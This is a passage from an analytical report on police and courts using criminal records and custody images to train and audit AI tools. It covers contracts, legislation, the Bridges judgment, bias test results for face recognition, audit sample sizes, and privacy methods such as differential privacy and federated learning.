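For example, many American cities signed a standard agreement in the early 2020s with Axon, which makes body cameras and Draft One. Under the agreement, a police force owned its footage, but Axon could use extracts to develop and improve its products. Axon enrolled forces in this programme by default, and those that objected had to opt out. It promised commercially reasonable efforts to remove anything that could identify a person. A force could also tick a box to join a second tier, in which Axon could use material without making that promise.

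The agreement gave examples of the first tier. To improve transcription, Axon would leave out identifying text and split the rest into single words. To improve plate reading, it would separate the characters so that nobody could reassemble the plate. To recognise gunshots, it would extract speech-free clips shorter than a second. These protections are strong for simple tasks but would be much harder to apply to a model that writes police reports, because such a model has to learn from whole passages about what people did.

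A force that withdrew could have its extracts deleted within 30 days. Axon also had to delete anything it had made from them that could reasonably be linked to that force. A model trained on extracts from hundreds of forces might not be traceable to any one of them, in which case Axon could keep it. Only the police force could withdraw, so the man in the footage had no say. Cities can negotiate and companies revise their terms, so current contracts may differ.

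The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes order a company to delete a model as well as the data it was trained on. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models built with photos from users it had misled. It might require the same of a police contractor that trained a model on records after promising not to, but it doesn't regulate police departments.

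Police departments could write better terms themselves. *Police AI Policies*, a set of model provisions for American agencies, recommends keeping data for the shortest practicable period. It also recommends that, before sharing data, an agency sign a written agreement that states the purpose, the time limit and any restrictions on use. But the sharing provision covers data given to "another agency", so a department could adopt it word for word and still let its software supplier train on all its data.

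### State laws on police AI

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required police to disclose when AI helped to write a report and to keep the first draft. It also forbids contractors to sell, share or otherwise use information that police provide for AI processing, except for the police agency's own purposes or under a court order. But contractors may still access data for "accuracy improvement" and "system refinement", which could cover a good deal of training, depending on how courts read those terms.

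Other state laws affect training less directly. A 2025 Utah law requires police to have a policy on generative AI and to label reports written with it. A 2025 Virginia law on licence plate readers makes police delete most of the data after 21 days, which leaves little to train on unless someone copies the data first.

In November 2026, New York lawmakers were considering limits on license plate readers because of concerns about how agencies collect, store and share the data (Wooten, 2026, *NY lawmakers weigh new restrictions on license plate reader cameras*). The main bill would generally require agencies to delete plate data within 48 hours. It was still in committee when two Assembly committees held a hearing on police AI in Manhattan on 30 November.

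Raymond Tierney, who leads New York's association of district attorneys, said that AI helps investigators sort information and solve cases, and that prosecutors should remain responsible for decisions. Defence lawyers asked how much police can collect and who can see it. According to *Police use of AI in New York* (2026), a local news report, the attorney general's office wanted to start with disclosure of the tools agencies use and the policies that govern them. A bill in the New York State Legislature would require an inventory of any AI that aids criminal investigations and a public policy for its use.

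New Jersey is at an earlier stage. Janoski (2026) reported in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* that the sponsors of a bill there want to find out how police use AI before they choose restrictions. An inventory of the tools police use would be a useful start, because Daniel can't object to a tool he has never heard of. But it could miss training entirely if it leaves out the records suppliers use to train those tools.

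### The federal framework of March 2026

Federal policy has moved towards opening more data. The Trump White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress pay to make federal datasets available to companies and universities "in AI-ready formats" for training. The framework supports limits on collecting children's data for training, but it does not exclude criminal records from this recommendation or warn about their quality. A decade earlier, a White House report had cautioned that "criminal justice data is notoriously poor", as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in 2024.

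The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence is a set of recommendations that Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) describe as nonbinding in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It would not repeal the Privacy Act or the rules on criminal histories. Many federal crime statistics are already public without names, so opening them would change little.

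Its proposals on state law could matter more. Under them, Congress would bar states from regulating AI development but leave them free to regulate their own use of AI, including in procurement and law enforcement. A law like California's could count as either, because it regulates what police buy but also restricts how a developer improves its model. A state could reduce the risk of being overridden by putting the restriction in its police contracts. A general ban on training commercial models with sealed records would be at greater risk, since it would apply to developers who had never sold anything to the state.

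### Open courts and bulk reuse

Limits on reuse can also make it harder for outsiders to check the courts, because they depend on public records to do so. ProPublica used these records to examine COMPAS, and Ash and colleagues could detect the high false positive rate for Native American defendants only because Wisconsin gave them bulk access. A court that released no bulk data would spare defendants some exposure, but it would also shield judges and software companies from scrutiny. In the rap sheet case, the journalists were asking about defence contracts, and the blanket rule stopped them regardless of their reasons.

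The law treats publishing a news story differently from obtaining records in bulk. Once a journalist has lawfully obtained a fact from a public record, the First Amendment makes it very hard to punish them for publishing it. In 1989 the Supreme Court overturned damages against a Florida newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. Ten years later, the Court rejected a broad challenge to a California law that released arrested people's addresses for purposes such as journalism and research, but not for selling products, partly because the state did not have to release the addresses at all.

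Conditions on bulk access would therefore probably survive a court challenge more easily than a ban on training with records that people already lawfully hold. A court system could give journalists and researchers the whole dataset while requiring a company to keep it out of commercial products. It could also require every recipient to remove cases that judges later seal. Pennsylvania's court administration already sends recipients of its bulk data regular lists of cases to remove. Recipients can use those lists to keep a database current, but a model already trained on the old version would need separate treatment.

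## How should privacy be weighed against fairness and accuracy?

Where the law lets police train a model on Daniel's photograph, they still have to decide whether they should. Judges often assess intrusions with a test called proportionality, which the UK Supreme Court set out as four questions in *Bank Mellat* (2013). Does the measure serve a legitimate aim? Does it work? Is there a less intrusive way to achieve it? Does the gain outweigh the harm to the people affected? For training data, it makes sense to ask these questions about the whole dataset, as with the EU's test of strict necessity.

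| Question | Evidence needed for a dataset |
|---|---|
| Is the aim legitimate? | A written statement of which error the data should reduce, for which group, and in which decision |
| Does it work? | A trial in which part of the data reduces that error, and evidence that the model is useful at all |
| Is there a less intrusive way? | The same test run on alternatives, such as fewer people, volunteers or a different product |
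| Is it worth the cost? | Estimates of how many people would gain and how many the project would expose, and then a judgement |

A vague aim such as "more accurate AI" makes the other questions impossible to answer, because almost any data might serve it. New records may also improve a model that does little good. Police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces in a £320,000 trial that produced one false match and no direct arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). In Scotland, about 98% of searches of stored photographs found no potential match, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner considered the technology's overall effectiveness limited.

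Gikay (2026), responding to a government consultation, argues that face recognition is effective at catching suspects and people wanted by the courts. This could be true even if searches rarely succeed, because each search takes little effort and one success may solve a serious crime. But a police force that wants to train on more people's faces should first show what its current tool has achieved.

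### Can privacy rules hide discrimination?

The EU's AI Act lets developers use ethnicity data to check for bias, but that is little help if nobody recorded people's ethnicity. In *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (2023), Gupta, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University examined this problem in the US federal government. President Biden had ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes were equitable, and 21 of the 25 that filed plans described missing demographic data as a substantial barrier.

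The researchers put much of the blame on the Privacy Act of 1974, which tells agencies to collect only the personal data they need and limits how they share it. Some of the resulting practices protected nobody, such as the Department of Agriculture having staff guess people's race from their appearance to fill gaps in its records, which it did as late as 2022.

But the figure of 21 out of 25 shows only that data was missing, and the Privacy Act was one of several causes. Gupta and colleagues also describe a separate law that bans collecting race data for many loans, slow approval of new forms, outdated computer systems, and officials who feared lawsuits over what the data might reveal. Weakening privacy law would not fix most of these problems. The brief is also mainly about benefits and services. British police already ask Daniel for his ethnicity when they search him, so they are more likely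 to lack a reliable record of who committed crimes than data on ethnicity.

Gupta and colleagues propose letting agencies link their records to measure disparities, but keeping the demographic data away from staff who make decisions about individuals. For example, the Treasury's tax analysts could see census data on race while the Internal Revenue Service's auditors could not. This barrier works only if future governments respect it. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau supplied data that helped officials round up Japanese Americans.

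The argument supports measuring discrimination, which may take a few thousand records, but not training models on everybody's records. The security think tank RUSI argues more directly for better training data in *Police.AI*, warning that models learn false patterns from incomplete or incorrect police records. RUSI is mainly concerned that the British government's drive to cut police paperwork will make records worse. An agency could address that by filling in existing forms properly, without adding anyone to a database.

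### The Bridges case

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) involved a privacy safeguard that made bias harder to detect. South Wales Police had used live face recognition in Cardiff, comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and almost immediately deleting those that didn't match. Edward Bridges, who was near the cameras twice, challenged the system's use partly under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

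Bridges claimed that the police had never properly checked whether the software was biased, though he didn't claim that it was. The judges agreed with him and held that a public body without the relevant information has a duty to take reasonable steps to get it.

The police relied partly on a review by one of their constables, who found that 208 of 290 alerts were wrong, 124 of them for men and 84 for women. Those counts can't show which sex had the higher false alert rate. If 50,000 men and 50,000 women had walked past, the rate would have been higher for men, at 0.25% against 0.17%. If 80,000 men and 20,000 women had walked past, it would have been higher for women, at 0.42% against 0.16%. Nobody knew how many men and women had walked past, because the system had deleted their data.

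The police also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that a human check did not excuse the force from finding out about its software. The manufacturer had refused, on commercial grounds, to disclose its training data. The judges called this understandable but said it did not release the police from their own duty.

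The judgment doesn't require police to keep every passer-by's face. The judges said police could satisfy themselves about bias "directly or by way of independent verification". A tester who recruits volunteers knows how many men and women took part, so the police can go on deleting the faces of passers-by. Police don't necessarily need to see the training data either, although an expert for Bridges thought they did. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still make unequal errors, which would show up in tests of the finished model but not in a count of the training photographs.

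*Bridges* has limits as a protection against bias. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask whether the government or the affected person should have to test an algorithm. *Bridges* puts much of that burden on the government. But the equality duty governs only how a public body makes decisions, so a police force could find bias, consider it seriously and keep using the algorithm, although separate rules against discrimination would still apply. The judgment also had a narrow practical effect. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, forces paused live facial recognition for nearly two years, but searches of stored custody images continued and reached 85,000 in 2022.

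### What British tests of face recognition found

British police now have the kind of test that was missing in *Bridges*. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the national measurement institute, tested the NeoFace algorithm for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The results depended on the threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. ID Tech Wire reported that Black people received significantly more false positives at thresholds of 0.58 and below, but nobody received any at 0.64.

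The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm used to search the Police National Database. The test used photographs of two groups. The first was 401 recruits from acting agencies and the police cadets, who gave informed consent. The second was about 116,000 people whose custody images filled out the gallery, and the laboratory mentions no consent from them.

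The gallery held about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of men and women from three broad ethnic groups. Testers ran 3,513 searches for recruits whose photograph was in the gallery and 3,914 for recruits whose photograph was not.

| Threshold | Right person found | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
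| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

*The last four columns give the share of searches that returned a wrong person when the right one was not in the gallery.*

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was almost 100 times as high for Black women as for white women. The direction of that difference is not in doubt, but the multiple is very uncertain because it seems to rest on about one false match in roughly 800 searches for white women. A second false match would have halved the multiple. The person harmed is usually another woman of the same group whose custody image the software wrongly returns, rather than the woman in the search photograph.

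Police could reduce this bias without new data by raising the threshold, and they briefly did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order the next month because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

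Some of the lost matches must have been wrong, so the loss is less serious than it looks. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same were true of police searches, most of the missing leads would have pointed to the wrong person. It may not be, because the recruits' photographs were generally good and police often search with blurred stills from security cameras. Checking a sample of the lost leads could have settled this. Forces told police chiefs that the higher threshold made the tool less useful, but a count of leads can't show how many were correct.

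The replacement the Home Office bought comes from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same recruits' photographs, and the Home Office's *Summary* of the test reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. The laboratory used the photographs again to test a live system from Corsight. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that the laboratory found no significant differences at two of the three thresholds it examined. Photographs of 401 consenting people have therefore helped to test four companies' products.

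Testing did not make police use the results well. In November 2026, inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, not evidence, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. The inspectors also reported continuing bias. Police had recorded no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but Russell Webster's summary of a parliamentary briefing describes how an Asian man was wrongfully arrested after such a search in January 2026.

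An unbiased algorithm can't correct a biased choice of whom to search for, and more training photographs would not change whom officers choose to scan. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that 24% of the people South Wales officers chose to scan with their phones in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with 11% of people arrested in the area and about 7% of its population. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

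### How many people does an audit need?

An audit usually needs records on far fewer people than training does. Auditors can copy a random sample of existing records, run the tool on it once, publish the error rates and delete the copy. The supplier never has to see the records, which also stops it from training on the test data. Encrypted audits could reduce the exposure further.

The sample an auditor needs depends on the claim. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, the usual formula is

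n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Suppose an auditor expects a risk tool to have a false positive rate of about 20% and wants to measure it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The auditor needs about 1,540 people in each group (3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0004) who were not arrested again, because only they can be false positives. If 30% of people are re-arrested, the full sample must include about 2,200 people from each group.

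| Quantity to measure | Margin | Relevant cases | People in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate near 20% | ± 5 points | 250 not re-arrested | 350 |
| False positive rate near 20% | ± 2 points | 1,540 not re-arrested | 2,200 |
| False positive rate near 20% | ± 1 point | 6,150 not re-arrested | 8,800 |
| Miss rate near 80%, rare outcome | ± 5 points | 250 with the outcome | 5,500 |

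*Sample for each group. The first three rows assume that 30% of people are re-arrested, and the last that 4.5% have the outcome, as in the Ministry of Justice's data on men and serious violence.*

Halving the margin of error requires four times as large a sample, so an agency should decide how precise it needs to be before it asks for records. Comparing two groups also takes more people than measuring one with the same precision. With 1,540 relevant people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points. A sample that size is enough to detect the 13-point gap between Native American and Hispanic defendants in Wisconsin, but not a two-point gap.

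Face recognition requires a different calculation because suppliers often claim that false matches are extremely rare. If the false match rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent comparisons is (1 − f)ⁿ. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 10,000 needs enough comparisons to bring that chance down to 5% when f is exactly 1 in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 comparisons with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error.

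Independence matters because testers often photograph the same person many times, and some faces are unusually easy to confuse. In *Bridges*, many of the false alerts for women matched just two people on the watchlist. In the Cognitec test, the 60 Black women provided roughly 590 searches. Judging by the laboratory's margin of error, those searches are about as informative as 130 independent ones. Recruiting another 60 women would therefore add much more information than taking more pictures of the same women.

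A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would also be far too high for the national database, where a search would return 1,900 wrong faces on average. But testers don't need every photograph police hold. The laboratory's gallery revealed the bias, though it was only about 1% of the size of the national database. Because that gallery was so much smaller, the absence of false matches at a threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a real search would return none.

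### Should developers add more Black faces?

Cognitec says it has extended its training images to reduce demographic differences, though it is describing its own product. The programmer Nabil Hassein opposed this remedy in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), arguing that Black people have no reason to help build technology that makes it easier for the state to recognise and watch them.

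Whether bad software protects people depends on the kind of error it makes. At the strictest threshold in the Cognitec test, the software found 87% of Black people who were in the gallery, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people. Black people were therefore slightly harder for police to find, which fits Hassein's argument. But at looser thresholds, the software wrongly returned Black women far more often than white women, and that kind of error does not protect innocent women.

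Hassein could reply that police use a tool more when it improves. After an upgrade to the national search software in 2021, Home Office tests found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, and annual searches rose from nearly 20,000 to 85,000. The improvement may not have caused all of that growth. To illustrate with invented rates, if the false positive rate had halved from 4% to 2%, the number of searches returning a wrong person would still have risen from 800 to 1,700. Fairness researchers usually compare rates, but the total number of errors also matters to the people wrongly listed.

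Deborah Raji, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that even well-meant audits of face recognition can harm the groups they are supposed to protect. One reason is that collecting a balanced dataset means including a much larger share of the people in a small group. The Cognitec test used about 30,000 custody images of Black women and as many of white men. At the national arrest rates the laboratory cites, police would need more than five years to photograph that many Black women, but only about a month for that many white men.

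This objection applies strongly to training on custody images but only weakly to testing on paid volunteers, because volunteers can refuse and the laboratory needed only 111 who were Black. Developers can still recruit badly. In 2019, contractors collecting data on diverse faces for Google reportedly approached homeless Black people in Atlanta and offered them $5 gift cards.

Other critics object to the use of the technology itself, so they don't want anyone to improve it. Privacy International (2026) told the British government to first ask whether to deploy such technology at all, and to prohibit uses that pose too grave a harm. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024), Haque, Saxena and colleagues let 39 Milwaukee residents try software that maps crime for police. The residents questioned its core purpose as well as how it worked. A more accurate version of such software may still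 direct officers to the wrong problem, and do so more efficiently.

Only a few of the 111 people interviewed for *Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI* (Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson, 2023) wanted police to stop using AI. The interviewers asked people in eight countries how police should protect them from the harms of AI. Many wanted training, regulation or human checks, and some wanted police to collect less data. The sample was not representative, and the interviewers asked about terrorism and cybercrime, which may have made people more accepting of police use of AI.

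Refusing to improve a tool makes most sense when the refusal might stop its use. If police will use it anyway, the refusal harms the people the tool misidentifies. Refusing to *test* it is harder to defend, because critics need evidence of errors as much as police do. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports that Essex Police paused live face recognition after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. Testing can also make a tool seem more respectable, as critics fear. The Home Office responded to evidence of bias by buying another algorithm rather than giving up face searches.

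### A request for 50,000 photographs

Suppose a supplier tells the Home Office that its algorithm often confuses Black women because it was trained on too few of them, and asks for custody images of 50,000 Black women to train a better version. The laboratory's figures include about 5,400 arrests of Black women in 2021/22. At that rate, collecting the images would take more than nine years, even if police arrested nobody twice. The images would almost certainly include many women who were never convicted.

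The aim is easy to justify if it is to stop police from suspecting the wrong women. The justification would be weaker if the supplier mainly wanted a better product to sell abroad, so the Home Office should forbid other uses in the contract.

The proposal may well work, since custody photographs have reliable labels. But the supplier should have to show this first with photographs of, say, 2,000 women who agreed to take part. If false positives barely fell, there would be little reason to continue. The Home Office would also need a larger test group. With only 60 Black women, it would be hard to tell whether a fall from 10% to 5% was luck. Running both versions on the same women would help.

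The hardest requirement for the request to meet is that there be no less intrusive option. The Home Office could raise the threshold, buy a different algorithm, or install a newer version of the one it has. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the national database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and the company says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias.

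Police could also delete the custody images they should not have kept, which the 2026 inspection found were still in use or storage. Deleting them would protect privacy and improve accuracy, because a smaller gallery produces fewer false matches and a woman whose photograph is gone can't be wrongly matched. The ICO's audits of police forces also call for both shorter retention and checks on bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

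Another product would also have been trained on photographs of people's faces. If the supplier won't disclose its training data, the Home Office may only be moving the intrusion to people in another country by buying it. It should ask where the photographs came from before treating the purchase as the less intrusive choice.

If every alternative failed, the Home Office would have to weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss of privacy. If 1% of the roughly 25,000 monthly searches were for Black women, matching their share of the arrests the laboratory counted, and the false positive rate fell from 10% to 5%, about 150 fewer searches a year would return the wrong woman. This figure is rough because it assumes that none of the women police were looking for was in the gallery, which makes it too high, and that the national gallery is no larger than the test gallery, which makes it too low.

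On current evidence, the proposal fails because the Home Office can try several less intrusive options first. A request to test on another 200 paid volunteers would pass.

### Where facts run out

Two people could accept all these figures and still disagree about the 50,000 photographs. One might think that keeping 150 women a year off lists of suspects justifies a small risk of exposure for everyone in the dataset. The other might think it wrong to take more from women whom police have already photographed against their will, even if women like them would benefit.

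They might also disagree about whether small intrusions add up. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal rejected a separate argument that the scanning was disproportionate, reasoning that a negligible effect on one person does not become weighty because it is repeated across many people. That reasoning is persuasive when a system deletes faces almost immediately, but less so for a stored training set, because a single breach could expose all 50,000 women at once.

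Choosing a threshold requires a similar judgement. A stricter threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses some offenders, and the woman Daniel robbed might reasonably want police to accept more false leads. No formula can determine how many false leads are worth one correct identification. An agency can at least publish the number it has chosen so that others can object.

Another question is who should decide. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an independent body with powers to monitor police and enforce standards. In 2024 the police made the choice themselves. Ministers learned of the bias that October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that the regulator did not hear about it until more than a year later,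 despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

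## Which technical methods reduce exposure, and what do they cost?

Technical methods can make a breach of a dataset like the 50,000 photographs less likely or less harmful, which makes a project easier to justify. But with each method, somebody still has full access to the records, and several methods make models less accurate, often for the small groups that the extra data was supposed to help.

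| Method | Whom it mainly protects against | Cost to accuracy | Use on criminal legal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction: remove names and other details | People who search by name | Low for statistics, higher for text | Routine in many courts |
| Secure research environment: analysts work inside a closed system | Anyone who would copy the data | None | Established in Britain and the US |
| Differential privacy: add measured noise | Anyone who studies the results | Highest for small groups | Experiments |
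| Federated learning: each agency keeps its records | The body that would otherwise pool them | Depends on how similar the agencies' data are | Mostly research |
| Secure computation: calculate on scrambled data | The company and the auditor | Small in most tests | Experiments |
| Synthetic records: invent people who fit the real patterns | Anyone who receives the dataset | Often higher for small groups | Little documented use |
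| Machine unlearning: remove a record's influence from a model | Users of the model | Varies by method | Apparently none |

### Redaction and pseudonyms

If a developer replaces Daniel's name with a code, nobody can find his record by searching for his name. Deciding what else to remove is harder. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) argued in *Pile of Law* that language model developers could borrow the rules courts already follow. They assembled about 256 gigabytes of legal text from 35 sources, mostly American, and compared how different countries treat people named in legal records.

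| Courts | Adults in criminal cases | Children |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Names are public, but courts redact birth dates, addresses and account numbers | Criminal records are confidential |
| Canada | Public, but courts may seal a record after a period of good behaviour | Criminal records are always confidential |
| Germany | Confidential three to five years after the sentence ends | The public has no access to criminal records |

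*Rules as summarised by Henderson and colleagues.*

The researchers suggest treating the American federal rules as a minimum. Developers would then almost always remove birth dates, identity and account numbers, and children's names. These rules can apply even to facts that are public elsewhere. For example, the federal ban on birth dates in court filings applies even if someone could find the date another way.

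Other privacy decisions depend on context. The US Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions with full names and others with initials, so Henderson and colleagues trained a small model to predict which it would use. The model scored about 80% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. If both were 80%, the model would miss one in five passages that needed initials.

The researchers then added a sentence to ordinary biographies to see how the model's recommendation changed. Mentioning asylum or torture made the model more likely to recommend initials, while mentioning a criminal offence made it less likely. This matches American rules, but it means the filter would protect people like Daniel least. A German developer who used it would adopt an approach that German courts have rejected.

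Redacting too much also damages the text. If every name were removed from "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote", it would be unclear to a reader or a model which case or judge was meant. For this reason, Henderson and colleagues left most names in. They checked for social security numbers and accepted removal requests, but normally expected people to ask the original source first.

This process is modelled on the one at CourtListener, a free archive of American court documents. Its operator, Free Law Project (2018), wrote that it often receives removal requests but doesn't think it should act as an "extra-judicial body" deciding which to grant. Someone with an old conviction may therefore have to go back to court to have the record removed from a training set.

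Courts increasingly automate redaction. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) lists tools for Finnish legal texts, German court decisions, scanned Swiss rulings and law enforcement documents. These tools save staff time, but they can't remove the events that make a case recognisable. When Wen and Li masked names and similar details in a sample of their interviews, at least one of the AI agents they tested still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the sample. This overstates the success a single attacker could expect, because the sample was specially selected and an interview counted if any agent identified the speaker. Even so, redaction works better against casual readers than determined ones.

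### Secure research environments

A secure research environment keeps the records on one protected system. The agency replaces names with codes and links each person's records. Approved researchers then analyze the records on that system, often without internet access or any way to download files, and staff check each result before releasing it.

The Ministry of Justice's Data First programme gives researchers this kind of access to linked court, prison and probation records. In the United States, the University of Michigan and the Census Bureau run a similar arrangement for criminal records from many states.

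Analysts see the real data without names, so accuracy doesn't suffer. The system can also log what they open, which solves the problem of unmonitored bulk extracts. The main drawbacks are expense and delay, since approval can take months. Linking records also creates a fuller account of each person than any one agency held, so an intruder would learn more.

The weak point is checking what leaves the system. Staff can look for small counts in a table and read all 40 weights of a simple risk tool, but they can't tell whether a language model has memorised a witness statement by reading its billions of parameters. A cautious operator would keep such a model inside the system and release only its test results. That would work for an audit, but not for a tool that probation officers use every day.

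### Differential privacy

Tables that look harmless separately can reveal information about one person when combined. Suppose staff approve a table showing 12 women with arson convictions in one area, and later approve another showing 11 such women under 70. Both tables pass a rule that no count may be below ten, but subtracting one count from the other shows that exactly one of the women is 70 or over.

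Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that no result depends much on any one person. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set of possible results S, a procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy a person can lose, so a lower ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.5, with δ at zero, no result is more than 1.65 times as likely with Daniel's record as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that he was in the data could become at most 62% sure from the result. At ε = 5, they could in the worst case become more than 99% sure.

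The usual method for a count adds noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. One person can change a count by at most one, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 2.8 at ε = 0.5.

| True count | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 120 | 2.8 | 2.4% |
| 1,200 | 2.8 | 0.24% |
| 12,000 | 2.8 | 0.02% |

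The noise is the same size in every row because hiding one person takes as much noise in a large group as in a small one. It hardly affects the large count, but it could change a count of 12 women to 8 or 16. An auditor comparing error rates would have the most trouble with the groups that already had too few people.

Each additional question weakens the privacy guarantee, because someone could ask the same question repeatedly and average out the noise. Ten counts about the same people, each at ε = 0.5, add up to ε = 5.

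Criminal records raise another difficulty because one person may have many of them. If each row is an arrest and someone has four, a guarantee of ε = 0.5 per row weakens to ε = 2 for that person. A result could then be up to about 7.4 times as likely with their records as without them. An agency should define its guarantee per person, because a per-row guarantee gives the weakest protection to people with the longest records.

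### What noise does to a trained model

Developers can also add noise while they train a model. A model learns in small steps, and in each step every example pulls the parameters in some direction. In the most common private method, DP-SGD, the developer limits the strength of each pull, adds them up and then adds random noise. If the limit is 1, a pull of 4 shrinks to 1 and a pull of 0.5 stays the same.

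Limiting each example's influence on training tends to hurt groups that the model hasn't yet learned to predict, because their examples often have the largest influence and so are reduced the most. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, studied this effect in a simple image model and proved an upper bound on a group's error. The part of the bound due to privacy noise is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. All else equal, that part is 19 times as large for a group that makes up 5% of the data as for one that makes up 95%. The bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't predict its actual size.

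A common method is to train a model on public data first and use the sensitive records only in a final, private stage. Xu and Chen show that this helps less when the two kinds of data have less in common. Public photographs may therefore be a good start for a model that compares custody images, but a model that reads probation files may gain little from newspaper articles.

Demelius and colleagues tested DP-SGD on the COMPAS data at ε = 5, using a small neural network to predict re-arrest.

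| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy gap between men and women | Larger error-rate gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.3% | 4.9 points | 24.4 points |
| DP-SGD with the same settings | 54.6% | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| DP-SGD with settings chosen for it | 64.8% | 2.7 points | 28.5 points |

*The last column gives whichever gap is larger, in false positive rates or in false negative rates.*

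A developer who turned on privacy protection without tuning its settings would lose almost all of the model's advantage over predicting that nobody will be re-arrested, which is right about 52% of the time. The resulting model also looks much fairer in the last column, presumably because it gives nearly everyone the same prediction. Choosing better settings restored most of the accuracy and narrowed the accuracy gap, but not the gap in error rates. An agency could therefore make the same model look fair or unfair by reporting only one of these measures.

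Better settings didn't reliably help on the other datasets, and on one about employment they improved none of the fairness measures. Trying hundreds of settings on the same records also leaks some information that the stated ε of 5 doesn't include, although Demelius and colleagues cite evidence that the leak is usually small in practice.

Privacy risk can also differ between groups, so adding less noise is not always fairer to small ones. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) found that, in tests on images of handwritten digits, stronger differential privacy narrowed the differences in risk between groups.

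DP-SGD would solve a fairly minor problem for a risk tool with 40 weights trained on a national caseload, because such a tool retains little about any one person. It makes more sense for a language model trained on case files, where memorisation is a real danger. In either case, it protects people only from those who study the finished model, not from the developer, who still has the original records, or from a thief who copies them.

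### Federated learning

If the Ministry of Justice's violence study had used federated learning, the two police forces would not have sent copies of their records. In federated learning, a central server sends every force the same starting model. Each force trains it on its own records and returns only the changed parameters. The server averages these in proportion to the number of people in each force's data, then sends out a new version. If a force with 8,000 people in its data returns a value of 0.30 for a parameter and a force with 2,000 returns 0.50, the new value is 0.34.

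In federated learning, each organisation trains a model on its own records and returns only the parameters, so there is no need for a central collection that someone could steal. But the returned parameters can reveal information about people in a small dataset, so developers often encrypt them or add noise. The finished model can also memorise as much as one trained on pooled records.

Federated learning suits some projects better than others. A man known to police in both Manchester and Birmingham would count as two people. Forces also record different facts, so "earlier violence" might not mean the same thing in each. In the ministry's study, local forces held some of the predictors but the Police National Computer held the convictions, so no force could have trained the model without first obtaining conviction data from elsewhere. Some versions of federated learning can handle data split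 in this way, but the agencies must still find out which records belong to the same person.

Federated learning is more promising where sharing is legally difficult and each agency's data is complete on its own. GRACE, an EU research project, set out to use it to help police forces classify child abuse images without sharing the images with each other.

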